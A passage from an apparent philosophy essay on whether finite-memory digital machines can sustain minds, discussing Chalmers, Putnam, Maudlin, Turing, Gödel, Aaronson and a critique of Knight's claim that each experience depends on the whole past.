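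For a continuous mind, the result is weaker. Rounding would usually prevent a digital machine from following that particular mind's life for long. At best, shadowing would give the machine a life close to one that a slightly different mind of the same kind could have had. Turing thought this was enough to imitate a continuous machine in conversation. A digital computer couldn't predict such a machine's exact answer when asked for the value of π, but it could choose at random between numbers like 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner couldn't tell the difference. But someone who wanted their own life to continue might not be satisfied with a similar one.

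No machine with fixed memory can host all of an endless life that never repeats. Building infinitely many machines, with the first hosting one year of the life, the second hosting the first two years, and so on, wouldn't help. Every year would occur on some machine, but each machine would eventually run out of memory, so none would have an endless life.

A single machine with extendable memory could do better. If someone adds a 65th bit to our counter just before it overflows, it can run for another 585 years. A 66th bit adds another 1,169 years, and each later bit lasts twice as long as the one before. A mind that remembered everything would instead need new memory at a steady rate. In both cases the same computation continues after each addition, so on the computational theory the mind has no reason to notice the change.

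But a mind with endless novelty would have to keep gaining memory forever. Noosphere89's argument about Turing-equivalence only required that memory could be added, because that is enough to show what a program could compute. Experience depends on what the machine actually does. A 64-bit counter that could take a new bit at any time will still go back to zero after 585 years if nobody adds one. Whether physics allows endless additions depends on how much matter, space and energy the machine can reach.

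## Does memory that is never used affect present experience?

Suppose two computers run the same program, which according to the computational theory gives rise to a conscious mind. They started in the same state, receive the same input, and today go through the same steps. They differ only in how much spare memory they have. The smaller machine will run out and crash in a thousand years, while the larger could continue for a million years. Neither ever checks how much memory it has left. (If they did, they would get different results, and their computations would already differ.) Could the two minds feel different today?

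Unused memory seems not to affect present experience, because nothing the two machines do today involves it. But on Chalmers's account of implementation, the computation a machine carries out depends partly on what it would do in states it never enters. The two machines would do different things with a thousand years' worth of data, so they implement different computations. If experience depends on computation, their experiences might differ too.

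### What a machine would have done

The same problem arises with a three-bit counter and a four-bit counter that both start at zero. If we stop them at 5, they have gone through the same numbers. But the three-bit counter's rules include 7 → 0, and the four-bit counter's include 7 → 8. Chalmers requires a physical system to match every transition in the abstract machine's rules, including those that never occur. The match must hold "however it finds itself in the first state", so it makes no difference that neither counter has reached 7. If somebody set both to 7, one would go to 0 and the other to 8. Similarly, if an engineer gave both computers more data than the small one could hold, only the small one would crash.

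Chalmers thinks steps that never happen matter because a mind must at least be able to work in more than one way. A videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person did, but it would do so whatever happened around it.

Two different computations could still come with the same experience. Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. It doesn't follow that systems with different organisations have different experiences. Chalmers also points out that a single system implements many computations at once. The four-bit counter, for example, contains a three-bit counter. If we cover its leftmost digit, the other three run from 000 to 111 and then go back to 000. So our two computers could share much of their computation, and their experience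 might depend only on the shared part.

Dividing the two computers' states into parts makes it easier to see how much they share. Chalmers does this with a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn]. Each component corresponds to a separate region of the physical system and has its own rule for changing. In a binary counter, each digit changes when all the digits to its right are 1. The three rightmost digits follow this rule whether or not there is a fourth, so removing the fourth leaves their rules unchanged. Similarly, shortening a Turing machine's tape changes the rules only at the cut. Our two computers match if experience depends on the components in use and the rules that govern them, but not if it depends on the complete list. Chalmers's definition of implementation doesn't settle which of these matters.

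It also leaves open whether the required transitions may fail at the end of a run. Chalmers raises this question about a machine that stores a ready reply to every series of inputs up to a certain length. Whether it implements a program that could accept more inputs depends on whether such failures are allowed. Chalmers then asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off. If the failures are allowed, the small computer implements the large one's computation for a thousand years, but if they aren't, no mortal brain could implement an endless program either.

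### Putnam's theorem

Ignoring the states that a machine never enters would avoid these difficulties, but then almost anything would implement almost any computation, as Hilary Putnam argued in the 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state machine. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect.

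Chalmers sets out the proof using the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07:

1. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock, outside the rock, keep changing it.
2. Group all the states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the group s1. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s7. Because the rock never repeats a state, no state belongs to two groups.
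3. Choose a finite-state machine. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
4. Count the rock as being in state A whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
5. The rock now goes through the same sequence as the machine. Putnam adds that the laws of physics, together with the conditions around the rock, determine each change, so one state causes the next.

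The assumption that the rock never repeats a state is essential. Turing's wheel, with its three positions, does repeat:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine to implement | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 |

We have to label q1 as A in the first minute and as B in the fourth. One physical state can't stand for both, so the labelling fails after three minutes. The wheel could follow a sequence that repeats every three steps, like A, A, B, for as long as it kept turning. In general, a system that cycles through L states can keep following a machine only if the machine's sequence also repeats every L steps. The same limit would apply to a rock with a fixed number of states. It doesn't apply to Putnam's rock only because the rock's surroundings keep pushing it into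 new states.

Chalmers accepts the assumption for the sake of argument but makes two other objections to the proof. First, the rock's changes aren't reliable, because slightly different weather could have sent it into a state with no label. Second, the labels cover only a single run. If the machine's rules also include C → D but that run never reaches C, nothing about the rock corresponds to C.

But Chalmers then shows that a system can easily meet both objections. It needs a clock (a part that reliably goes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever somebody sets it). With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the states in the actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from C, and so on until every state has a label. The clock's last state has no known successor, so Chalmers supposes that the clock has infinitely many states, and thinks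 that most continuous systems probably contain such clocks. If physics allows only finitely many states, the clock must eventually stop or repeat, and the labels will usually fail, as they did for the wheel.

Chalmers concludes that a finite-state machine without input is too simple to describe a mind. Adding input helps less than one might expect. If a machine that always outputs zero also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing a machine that works out whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

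Dividing states into components rules out such cases in practice. A system could pass the test by relabelling only if every component recorded the previous state of every other component. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. A real computer passes because its parts affect one another in the right way. Without the requirement about states the system never enters, a rock would implement every mind, so anyone who drops it to make our two computers equivalent needs another way to exclude the rock.

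### Bishop's finite window

Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, avoids the explosion in size by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He claims that over a limited period a rock can go through the same states as a program running on one particular series of inputs, even if it may not implement the whole program. Bishop argues that this is enough to create a problem for the computational theory.

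*Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (Bishop, 2004) starts from a robot that is supposedly happy because of the program it runs. The robot has finitely many states, and its rules might send it from state A to B, C or D, depending on the input. But if we already know the input, only one of these steps can happen, and the branching rules reduce to a single path. We can lay out any loop in this path as a line, so three repetitions of a three-state loop become nine steps. We can then pair these steps with nine successive states of a cup of tea. If going through the sequence makes the robot happy, Bishop argues, it must make the tea happy too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program can't be what makes anything conscious.

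In this version, the tea needs only as many different states as there are steps in the chosen period, so a finite system with enough states would do, even if it eventually repeats. The program's unused memory is irrelevant to this argument, which considers only the states that occur.

The obvious reply is that the tea couldn't have responded to a different input. Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist, argued similarly that to recognise a piece of text, a machine must give the right answers in other cases as well as the actual one. Bishop accepts this for recognition but sees no reason to think that feeling something depends on what would have happened in other cases.

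Bishop supports this with a series of robots. The first has a normal program. In each later robot, an engineer replaces one of the program's choices with the step it takes on a given input. The last robot has no choices left and works like a music box, but on that input it behaves exactly like the first. If the first robot feels something and the last feels nothing, then somewhere in the series, removing options that the robot never used must have affected its experience.

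Ron Chrisley challenged this in the 2006 talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*. To make a choice, a computer must run a test, such as checking whether a number is above zero. Replacing the choice removes that test, so the robots differ in what they actually do, as well as in what they might have done. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can’t Feel Pain*, replied that software tools routinely remove tests with only one possible result, such as whether 11 is greater than 10. If these tests mattered, a robot's feelings would depend on which tool had prepared its program.

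That reply isn't very persuasive. The tools preserve a program's results but not its steps, and on the computational theory the steps are what matter. Chrisley's objection also shows that our two computers are a cleaner case than Bishop's robots, because removing the large machine's spare memory doesn't remove any test it carries out today.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that machinery which does nothing can't affect what a mind is feeling, even though it can determine which computation is taking place. The argument aims to show that three claims can't all be true:

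- For any conscious experience, there is a program such that any machine running it in the right way has that experience.
- A system can have a conscious experience only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over some period, they have the same experience during that period.

The last claim is stronger than the kind of supervenience introduced earlier, which requires only that any difference in experience come with some physical difference. Maudlin requires that difference to be in what is physically happening at the time.

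Maudlin begins with a Turing machine called Klara, whose program and starting tape supposedly produce an experience such as a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. We can run Klara once, write down the order in which it visits the troughs, and then rearrange them in that order from left to right. If Klara visits a trough more than once, we put another trough at each later position and join them with pipes so that they fill and empty together.

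A very simple device can now make the same changes to the tape that Klara made. A mechanical arm passes from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others. But the arm would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs, so it isn't carrying out any serious computation and, according to the second claim, can't have a toothache.

Maudlin then turns the arm into a machine called Olympia by giving each trough a float and a separate copy of Klara. The float is already set at the expected water level, and a chain connects it to the copy, which a block of wood jams at the corresponding step of the program. If the water is at the wrong level when the arm arrives, the float moves, pulls out the block and starts the copy, which takes over from the arm. Olympia would therefore respond correctly to any tape, so it counts as running Klara's program and, on the first claim, has a toothache.

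When Olympia runs on the original tape, however, every trough is as expected. No float moves, no chain tightens, and every copy of Klara stays still. Only the arm does anything, and it does exactly what it did before the equipment was added. If the third claim is true, adding the equipment can't have produced a toothache.

The difference in machinery can be small. Maudlin imagines sliding a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, without touching them. The gears would jam if the arm ever needed help, so Olympia no longer implements the program. In another version, the chains slowly rust while Olympia runs again and again. At some point they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and the toothache should suddenly vanish, although nothing moves differently.

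Maudlin argues that a change in what a system would do in other circumstances need not be a change in its physical activity. If we remove some pins from a pinball machine that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a shot that would have hit them would now go elsewhere. Similarly, suppose scientists record every neuron in a person's brain twice and find the same pattern of firing, but between the recordings somebody cut a connection that played no part in either. Maudlin thinks the scientists should conclude that the person had the same experience both times.

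(In the online thread started by Rudnyi (2017), in *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, Bruno Marchal notes that Marchal's own "movie-graph argument" is similar but avoids the issue of what would have happened.)

The spare memory in our large computer is like the untouched pins. To make the comparison exact, we should suppose this memory is switched off, because ordinary memory chips keep refreshing their contents even when no program is using them. Then the two machines go through the same physical activity, so Maudlin's third claim implies they have the same experience today.

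This doesn't create the same contradiction as Olympia, because our machine still carries out a very complex computation without the spare memory, while the arm carries out only a trivial one without the extra equipment. Maudlin accepts that, if the computational theory is true, infinitely many programs could presumably make a machine conscious. A defender of the theory can therefore say that the two machines implement different computations, each sufficient for the same experience.

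### Replies to Maudlin

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia doesn't compute at all while only the arm is moving, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia's arm moves the same way whatever is in the troughs, so the idle equipment doesn't turn its movement into a computation. Our two computers meet this condition because the contents of their memory cause their next steps, though the blank memory causes nothing in either of them.

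Valerie Gray Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. This distinction applies to spare memory. The large machine can compute some results that the small machine can't, but their actual computations today could still be the same.

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Colin Klein argues that the difficulty arises because consciousness seems to depend on activity, while computation seems to depend on structure. He proposes defining implementation in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways. For example, a glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Klein argues that this kind of theory lets defenders of the computational theory tie computation to activity and disregard superfluous structure.

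A defender could instead reject Maudlin's third claim and insist that idle machinery affects experience. Chalmers replies briefly to Maudlin that tendencies to respond are part of what makes something a computation. That is true on Chalmers's definition, but Maudlin asks why tendencies that are never triggered should affect a toothache.

The videotape example suggests that a mind must be able to respond differently, but the severed connection example suggests that unused parts don't matter. Both could be right if the parts currently at work must be able to respond differently, while parts that don't influence them make no difference. A brain with a severed but unused connection passes this test, while a videotape and Olympia's arm fail it.

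It can be hard to tell which parts are in use. A silent neuron may influence its neighbours by staying silent, and a memory cell containing a zero is in use if the program reads it. Spare memory is an easier case, because the program won't read it or write to it for a thousand years.

### Would the two minds feel different?

If only the sequence of states matters, the two machines have the same experience for a thousand years. But anyone who takes this view has to explain why Bishop's cup of tea isn't conscious. Bishop himself concludes that neither machine feels anything, in which case there would be no difference in experience to explain.

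If Maudlin is right that experience depends on present physical activity, the two machines again feel the same, if they feel anything. This is also true if experience requires working parts that could have responded differently, because those parts and their tendencies are the same in both machines. The large machine has room to learn more, but that unused capacity needn't affect how it feels, just as a person's headache doesn't depend on how many languages they could learn.

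The two minds could feel different today only on the strictest view, that experience depends on the machine's complete set of possible states. Even then they might feel the same, since different computations can come with the same experience. The view also has strange consequences. If the large machine's spare memory chips failed one at a time over the centuries, without the program ever using them, each failure would change the computation and could change the experience, although the mind would go on thinking and saying exactly the same things. If the machine's memory were extendable, its experience today might even depend on whether there was enough matter somewhere to build more of it.

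It is therefore reasonable to think that unused memory makes no difference to present experience. On the computational theory, this was the last condition needed for a finite machine to have the same experiences as an unlimited one until the finite machine's memory runs out.

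## Does a mind need more than a finite number of states?

A machine with fixed memory can do the same computations as one with unlimited memory until its memory runs out. If a mind needed only a fixed number of states, a machine with at least that many would never run out of memory while running it.

### Turing's limit on states of mind

When Turing (1936) introduced the Turing machine, a "computer" was a person who calculated by following rules, and the machine was a simplified model of that person. The person's next step depends on the symbols in front of them and on their "state of mind". Turing supposed that only finitely many states of mind matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them.

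Turing used the same reasoning for written symbols. Suppose we write by shading squares in greys from white (0) to black (1), and readers can't distinguish two shades that differ by less than 0.01. Then we can use at most 101 shades. Readers with sharper eyes could distinguish more, but still only finitely many.

The argument works for shades because they all lie between two extremes. It would fail for sticks if they could be any length, since infinitely many could each differ from all the others by at least a centimetre. Turing avoided this problem for symbols by treating each one as a pattern of ink in a square of fixed size. We need a similar assumption for states of mind, which is plausible for a brain of fixed size but less so for a mind that could keep growing.

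Turing also thought that the limit made little difference to calculation, because people can write down more symbols instead of using more complicated states of mind. When we add two long numbers on paper, for example, we only have to remember whether to carry a 1 from one column to the next, which takes two states of mind however long the numbers are. Someone doing a calculation could even forget everything after each step, if they left a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note.

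Turing's "states of mind" therefore correspond to a machine's settings, and Turing put no limit on the number of its complete states.

### Gödel's objection

In a 1972 note quoted in *Intuition and Ingenuity* (Chen, 2022), the logician Kurt Gödel accused Turing of a "philosophical error". Gödel objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". People understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep learning new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at each stage, but Gödel thought it could "converge toward infinity" as the mind develops.

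Gödel's example was the search for new axioms in set theory. Mathematicians can add axioms that assert the existence of larger and larger infinite sets, and Gödel thought this process could continue indefinitely as they came to understand the concept of a set better. But he admitted that nobody understood the process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure.

Suppose a mathematician can distinguish ten abstract concepts at age 20, a hundred at 40, a thousand at 60, and so on forever. The number of concepts is finite at every age but grows without limit. This is consistent with Turing's claim that infinitely many states would be confused with one another. Gödel denies only that a single limit holds for the mathematician's whole life. Turing didn't need such a limit, because his 1936 argument is about a person following a fixed set of rules.

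Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, similarly argues that Gödel misread Turing's purpose. Someone calculating mechanically isn't supposed to gain new understanding. Sieg sees no real disagreement about whether the number of states of mind is finite.

Turing had even allowed that people might go beyond any single method. In the 1936 paper, he defined a sequence called δ, whose digits record which machines would go on printing digits forever, and proved that no machine can compute it. He added that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to work out as many digits of δ as they liked, but "not by a uniform process". After enough digits, they would need an essentially new method.

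The logician Stephen Kleene dismissed Gödel's idea as "pie in the sky", because an algorithm must have instructions that someone can state in full before starting. Chen thinks this objection doesn't address Gödel's question, because Gödel accepted Turing's definition of an algorithm and was asking whether people also have reliable methods that aren't algorithms.

Hao Wang, who discussed these questions with Gödel, thought that how a mind develops matters more than how many states it has. If each stage follows from the one before by a computable rule, a single computer could keep modifying itself to match the mind. Turing's universal machine shows how this could work. It has a fixed number of internal states, but it can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine's rules. To imitate a developing mind, it could keep writing longer descriptions. Gödel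 might reply that nobody can write down an understanding of abstract concepts in this way. Counting states wouldn't settle that objection, because it concerns what symbols can express.

Longer descriptions need more tape, however. If a mind developed forever, as Gödel imagined, no machine with fixed memory could match it indefinitely.

Gödel didn't think that a brain could have endlessly many states either. In another version of the remark, which Wang published in 1974, Gödel said that Turing's argument becomes valid if there is no mind separate from matter and the brain works basically like a digital computer. He thought the second assumption very likely, but he regarded the first as a prejudice of the time and expected science to disprove it, perhaps by showing that the brain has too few nerve cells to do everything the mind does. In a passage that Koellner quotes, he also describes the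 brain as "to all appearances" a finite machine. His objection therefore gives anyone who thinks that minds depend entirely on brains no reason to expect a mind to have endlessly many states.

### Unlimited thoughts and a finite list

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave a different argument that people have more possible mental states than any machine has settings. They were criticising Hilary Putnam's early theory that each type of mental state, such as a particular belief, is one of the settings in a machine's table of rules.

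The table is a finite list by definition, but a person could believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on without end. If every belief needs its own setting, a table with a million settings can hold at most a million beliefs.

Since Block and Fodor set aside the limits of memory and lifespan, the argument would fail only if some psychological law restricted people to finitely many beliefs. A law that stopped people from believing absurd sums, such as 2 + 2 = 17, would not be enough, because infinitely many true sums would remain. Some true sums are too long for anybody to believe, but Block and Fodor attribute this to people's memory, not to how people represent arithmetic. They accept that other creatures might be different. A creature that had memorised its times tables but had no method for working out anything else would have a fixed set of arithmetical beliefs however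 much memory it had.

Block and Fodor also suggested how the computational theory could avoid the problem. Besides its settings, a machine has what they call computational states, such as having just typed a certain symbol or having just gone through 372 settings, and there is no limit to how many of these it could have. As Piccinini explains in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, defenders of the theory could therefore drop Putnam's claim that mental states are Turing machine settings and say that mental states are computational states in general.

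A thought could then correspond to a setting together with the contents of memory. Fodor later developed this into the theory that people think in a mental language. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the mental words JOHN, LOVES and MARY can combine into JOHN LOVES MARY or MARY LOVES JOHN. A thousand basic words would give 10^30 strings of ten words, though most would be meaningless. Strings have no maximum length, so a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules could produce an unlimited range of thoughts.

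Longer thoughts need more memory. It takes about ten bits to specify one word from a vocabulary of a thousand, so a million bits could store a string of about 100,000 words. A machine with fixed memory could therefore have only finitely many different thoughts.

Some critics think Fodor exaggerated how unlimited thought is, especially in animals. Randy Gallistel and Adam King defend a claim like Fodor's about the western scrub jay, which remembers what food it hid, where and when. According to the Encyclopedia, the number of computations a jay can carry out with these records is "for all practical purposes, infinite". But this is an example of the "fallacy of the virtually infinite". If a jay had a thousand hiding places and remembered only whether each was full or empty, there would be 2^1000 possible records, but storing any one of them would take only 1,000 bits.

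### Different thoughts and different experiences

The number of mental states also depends on how finely we distinguish them. Suppose we treat two states as the same only if they produce the same outputs and lead to the same next states. After 7, a three-bit counter returns to 0 while a four-bit counter goes on to 8, so their 7s are different states. Their 6s are then different because they lead to different 7s, and so on back to 0. The counters would have no states in common, even though both count from 0 to 7.

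Block and Fodor use this kind of reasoning to show that the standard is too strict for mental states, since it implies that the pain of stubbing a toe is different for someone who is likely to say "darn" than for someone who is likely to say "damn". If we used it to measure novelty, a mind could acquire an entirely new set of mental states by learning one new word, even if everything else felt the same.

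Thoughts that clearly differ might still feel the same. Block and Fodor's argument about unlimited thoughts concerns what people could believe or think, and a person can believe a sum without ever having consciously thought about it. Turing pointed out that we can't tell at a glance whether a row of sixteen nines and a row of fifteen nines are the same number. We have to go through the digits, which takes time. An unlimited range of thoughts could therefore come from thoughts that take longer and longer to think, even if the variety of experience at each moment is limited.

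### What a mind could do and what it does

A mind's *capacity* is what it could do with enough memory and time, and its *performance* is what it does with the memory and time it has. A child who has learnt to add on paper has the capacity to add two numbers with a trillion digits each, but at one digit per second this would take more than 30,000 years.

Block and Fodor's argument is about capacity. Psychologists have good reason to study capacity, because the method that explains how a child gets shorter sums right also applies to longer ones that the child will never attempt.

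Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, argues that a mind's computational capacity is not enough to predict how it will behave. In one example, two machines have to decide whether an object is a friend or a foe. One takes less than a second and the other takes nearly ten minutes. They can compute the same function, but a foe could destroy the slower machine before it finishes.

Performance matters for experience too, because a thought that someone could have had with a larger memory, but never did, adds nothing to their experience. Someone who had a new thought every second for 100 years would have about 3.2 billion thoughts, and a machine would need only 32 bits of memory to have a different state for each one. A mind would need far more memory than that to think at all, but it would not need an infinite amount for a human lifespan.

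### Counting possible lives

Aaronson's limit of (AB)^(KT) possible lives is also about performance. Each moment has A × B possible combinations of input from the senses and output to the muscles, and a life lasts at most T seconds of K moments each. If A and B were both 2 and a life had only three moments, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible lives.

Aaronson set K and T at 10^1000, which is far higher than they need to be. Neurons fire at most about once per millisecond, so K is probably below 1,000. With K at 1,000, a life of 100 years has about 3.2 trillion moments. If the inputs and outputs came to a million bits at every moment, there would be about 2 to the power of 3 billion billion possible lives. A complete record of one life's inputs and outputs would take up about 400,000 terabytes.

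The count assumes that A and B are finite. Aaronson defends this by supposing that a computer could, in principle, produce a virtual reality that a person couldn't tell from the real world. Turing's point about states too close to distinguish supports the same assumption, because differences too small for a person to notice don't need separate inputs.

Aaronson's formula counts histories of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show how many states the brain goes through to produce the outputs. But it implies that, for any given person, some finite-state machine could behave exactly like them for a whole lifetime. In the worst case, the machine could be a lookup table that stores an answer for every possible history of inputs.

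### Aaronson's case against Penrose

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues in the 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* that no computer could simulate a human mind. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that for any consistent set of formal rules F powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement G(F) that nobody can prove using those rules. A computer that only follows F can't prove G(F), but Penrose thinks a human mathematician can see that G(F) is true. He concludes that the brain must use some physical process that no Turing machine can simulate.

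A common objection is that mathematicians make mistakes, so they aren't following a consistent set of rules. A computer that was also allowed to make mistakes wouldn't be limited to F either. Aaronson accepts this objection and adds another: a person has only finitely many possible inputs and outputs in a lifetime, so a finite-state machine is enough to simulate their behaviour. It is then hard to see which human ability a computer couldn't match.

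Penrose had considered a similar objection, that a computer could store everything mathematicians have produced and will produce in the next thousand years. He replied that other computers could store lists of false theorems, or a jumble of true and false ones, and asked how we would know which to trust. A computer might have the right list by luck, but he called the odds against this "absurdly enormous".

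Aaronson thinks this answer contradicts Penrose's own position. Penrose distinguishes the view that a computer could simulate a conscious brain without being conscious from the view he prefers, that a computer couldn't even simulate the brain properly. If a stored list could reproduce everything mathematicians do, simulation is possible. Penrose could say that a list isn't a "proper" simulation, but Aaronson can't see how the two views would then differ.

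The count is correct, but it doesn't rule out noncomputable minds. Suppose somebody could reliably give any digit of Turing's sequence δ we asked for. A stored list could match the finitely many answers they gave in their life, but we would still have good reason to suspect they were doing something no computer could do. Penrose is right that the existence of a list doesn't explain where the answers come from. The objection about mistakes is stronger, because nobody has shown that mathematicians are reliable in this way.

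In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, Aaronson replies without needing the count, asking "why can't we play the same game with humans?" For example, Penrose couldn't truthfully assert "Penrose will never assert this sentence", though other people might see that it was true. Aaronson allows that computers and people may differ, since we can define exactly what a computer outputs by examining its workings. Whether we could do the same for a person depends on how the brain works, which is the point in dispute.

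Aaronson's 2001 note of doubt about the original essay, which puts it down to "a finitistic mood", doesn't single out any step as mistaken.

### Actual and ideal minds

Aaronson's count relies on a maximum lifespan, so it can't show what would happen to a mind that lived forever. Without that maximum, the number of possible lives is unlimited, but any one of them could still consist of the same few states repeated in different orders.

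A finite number of states seems to be enough for actual people. Turing's argument makes this plausible for a brain of fixed size, and Gödel agreed that the brain is probably a finite machine. Block and Fodor's argument doesn't imply otherwise, because it leaves out the limits of human memory and lifespan. Human experience could still have infinitely many possibilities, since it might depend on continuous quantities in the brain, but no one has shown that people need infinitely many states to think or feel as they do.

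An ideal mind could keep reaching new states forever only if it had both unlimited memory and an unlimited lifespan. A person with unlimited memory but a normal lifespan could think about much longer numbers, but would still use only a finite amount of memory before they died. An immortal person with fixed memory would have to keep forgetting old things to make room for new ones, and would eventually run out of new states.

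An immortal being with a fixed memory capacity would still have a mind. People already forget most of what happens to them, yet they have experiences. A mind needs an unbounded number of states only to remember ever more, or to keep entering new states forever.

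## Does each experience depend on the whole past?

A finite number of states seems to be enough for an ordinary human life, but Andrew Knight (2025) argues in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* that a brain has too few. He claims that what a person experiences now depends on every earlier moment of their life, so each new experience takes more memory than the last. By the end of a long life, a single experience would take more memory than the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, could provide. If he is right, finite memory is already a problem for people, not only for minds that live forever.

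### Why the memory would have to grow

Knight asks us to imagine drinking red wine on a beach at sunset. In one case, the previous sip was also red. In the other, it was white, and the taste of red comes as a surprise. The sights, sounds and tastes are the same in both cases, but the experiences differ, so present sensations alone don't determine present experience.

Knight calls everything a person could consciously distinguish at one instant a "stimulus frame", and uses L for the number of bits needed to specify one. If an experience depends on the present frame and the one before, then specifying it supposedly takes 2L bits. The earlier experience depended on a still earlier frame, and so on, so after n frames the total is n × L bits. The paper calls this growth exponential, but it is linear, since twice as many frames take twice as many bits. The person doesn't have to remember the earlier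 frames, just as the effect of a film's ending can depend on scenes the audience no longer recalls.

To estimate L, Knight allows 25,000 bits for sight, 320 for hearing, 40 each for smell and taste, and 150,000 for touch. The total is 175,400, which Knight rounds to 200,000. At 15 frames a second, a 100-year life would contain about 47.3 billion frames, or 9.46 × 10^15 bits. A brain with 86 billion neurons, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse would hold 2.8 × 10^15 bits, which is too small by a factor of 3.4. Knight concludes that the brain doesn't produce consciousness by itself, or that it works in some non-classical way, or that current estimates of its capacity are badly wrong.

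### Depending on every input without storing it

A machine with one bit of memory can depend on its entire past. One example is the machine that computes terms of the Thue–Morse sequence by flipping its bit at every 1. Programmers call the bit a *parity bit* because it shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. After a million inputs, the machine would now show something different if any one of them, even the first, had been different. By Knight's rule, with L equal to 1, specifying the machine's state should take a million bits, but it takes only one.

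Parity ignores the order of the inputs, and Knight thinks that the order of experiences matters too. But a machine can be sensitive to order with hardly any more memory. Suppose a machine stores a number, either 0, 1 or 2, and at each step doubles it, adds the input and keeps the remainder after division by 3. Starting from 0, the inputs 0, 1 leave it at 1, while 1, 0 leave it at 2. Changing any single input changes the result, and so does swapping two neighbouring inputs that differ. The machine has three states, so it needs about 1.6 bits of memory.

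The mistake is to confuse the size of a record with the size of a result. A full record of n frames may well take n × L bits. But experience is supposed to be the result of combining those frames, and that result can be much smaller than the frames themselves, just as the total on a shopping bill is a single number even though it depends on every price.

The wine example doesn't require much memory either, since one bit is enough to record whether the last sip was red or white. Knight contrasts it with a "conventional computational model" in which experience depends only on the current frame. But a finite-state machine's next state depends on its current state as well as its input, so past inputs can affect the next state through their effects on the current one. *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* describes the nervous system as "state-determined" in this sense, and adds that "we do not care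 how it came to be in that state".

### Which pasts a machine must tell apart

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which gives the number of states a machine needs to answer a yes-or-no question about a series of symbols it reads, such as whether the series contains an odd number of 1s. Two series belong to the same group if they have the same answer now and would still have the same answer as each other whenever the same symbols were added to the end of both. The smallest machine that always answers correctly has exactly one state for each group. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite-state machine can always answer correctly.

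Two series from different groups must leave the machine in different states. Otherwise it would treat them alike from then on and eventually give a wrong answer for one of them. Two series from the same group can share a state, because nothing that happens later could make the difference between them matter. The machine therefore needs only as many states as there are groups, which can be far fewer than the number of possible pasts.

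A parity machine sorts the 2^1,000,000 possible series of a million binary inputs into only two groups. A machine that had to recite all its inputs on request would have to distinguish every series, so it would need a million bits of memory. The theorem is about yes-or-no answers, but the same reasoning works for other outputs, and we can apply it to a mind by treating its experiences as the outputs.

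The figure of n × L bits would be right for a mind that resembled the reciting machine in that any two different pasts would lead to different experiences, either now or in some possible future. This condition can fail even if every past moment has some effect. In the parity machine, changing one input always changes the state, but changing a second input changes it back, so half of all possible pasts lead to the same state.

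Knight could allow some pasts to merge and still reach the same conclusion. Keeping about 30% of the information in 100 years of frames would be enough to overfill a brain of 2.8 × 10^15 bits, though that is still an enormous amount to keep.

### Do different pasts always feel different?

The 2025 paper cites *Killing Science Fiction* (Knight, 2019) in support of history-dependence. In that paper, Knight tries to prove a "Unique History Theorem", according to which every conscious state determines the history that led to it from an earlier conscious state. If this is true, two different streams of experience can never end in the same experience.

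In one of the paper's examples, a woman measures an electron and a screen briefly flashes the letter A or B, depending on the result. She is hungry, cold and bored either way. In another, a random error in a tax office's computer determines whether a man receives a cheque for $1,000 or a demand for $1,000. Knight finds it hard to imagine how the man's two possible lives could ever converge on the same experience, because the cheque and the demand would each set off their own chain of events. He might, for instance, crash his car while taking the cheque to the bank. Knight admits that convergence is easier to imagine for the flashed letter, which the woman might instantly forget. The man too might one day have "wholly forgotten" the cheque or demand, but this leaves open whether his later experience could be entirely free of its influence.

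The tax letter example makes it plausible that some events affect a person for life. But most moments are more like the flashed letter, or even less memorable, and Knight's total includes 15 moments every second.

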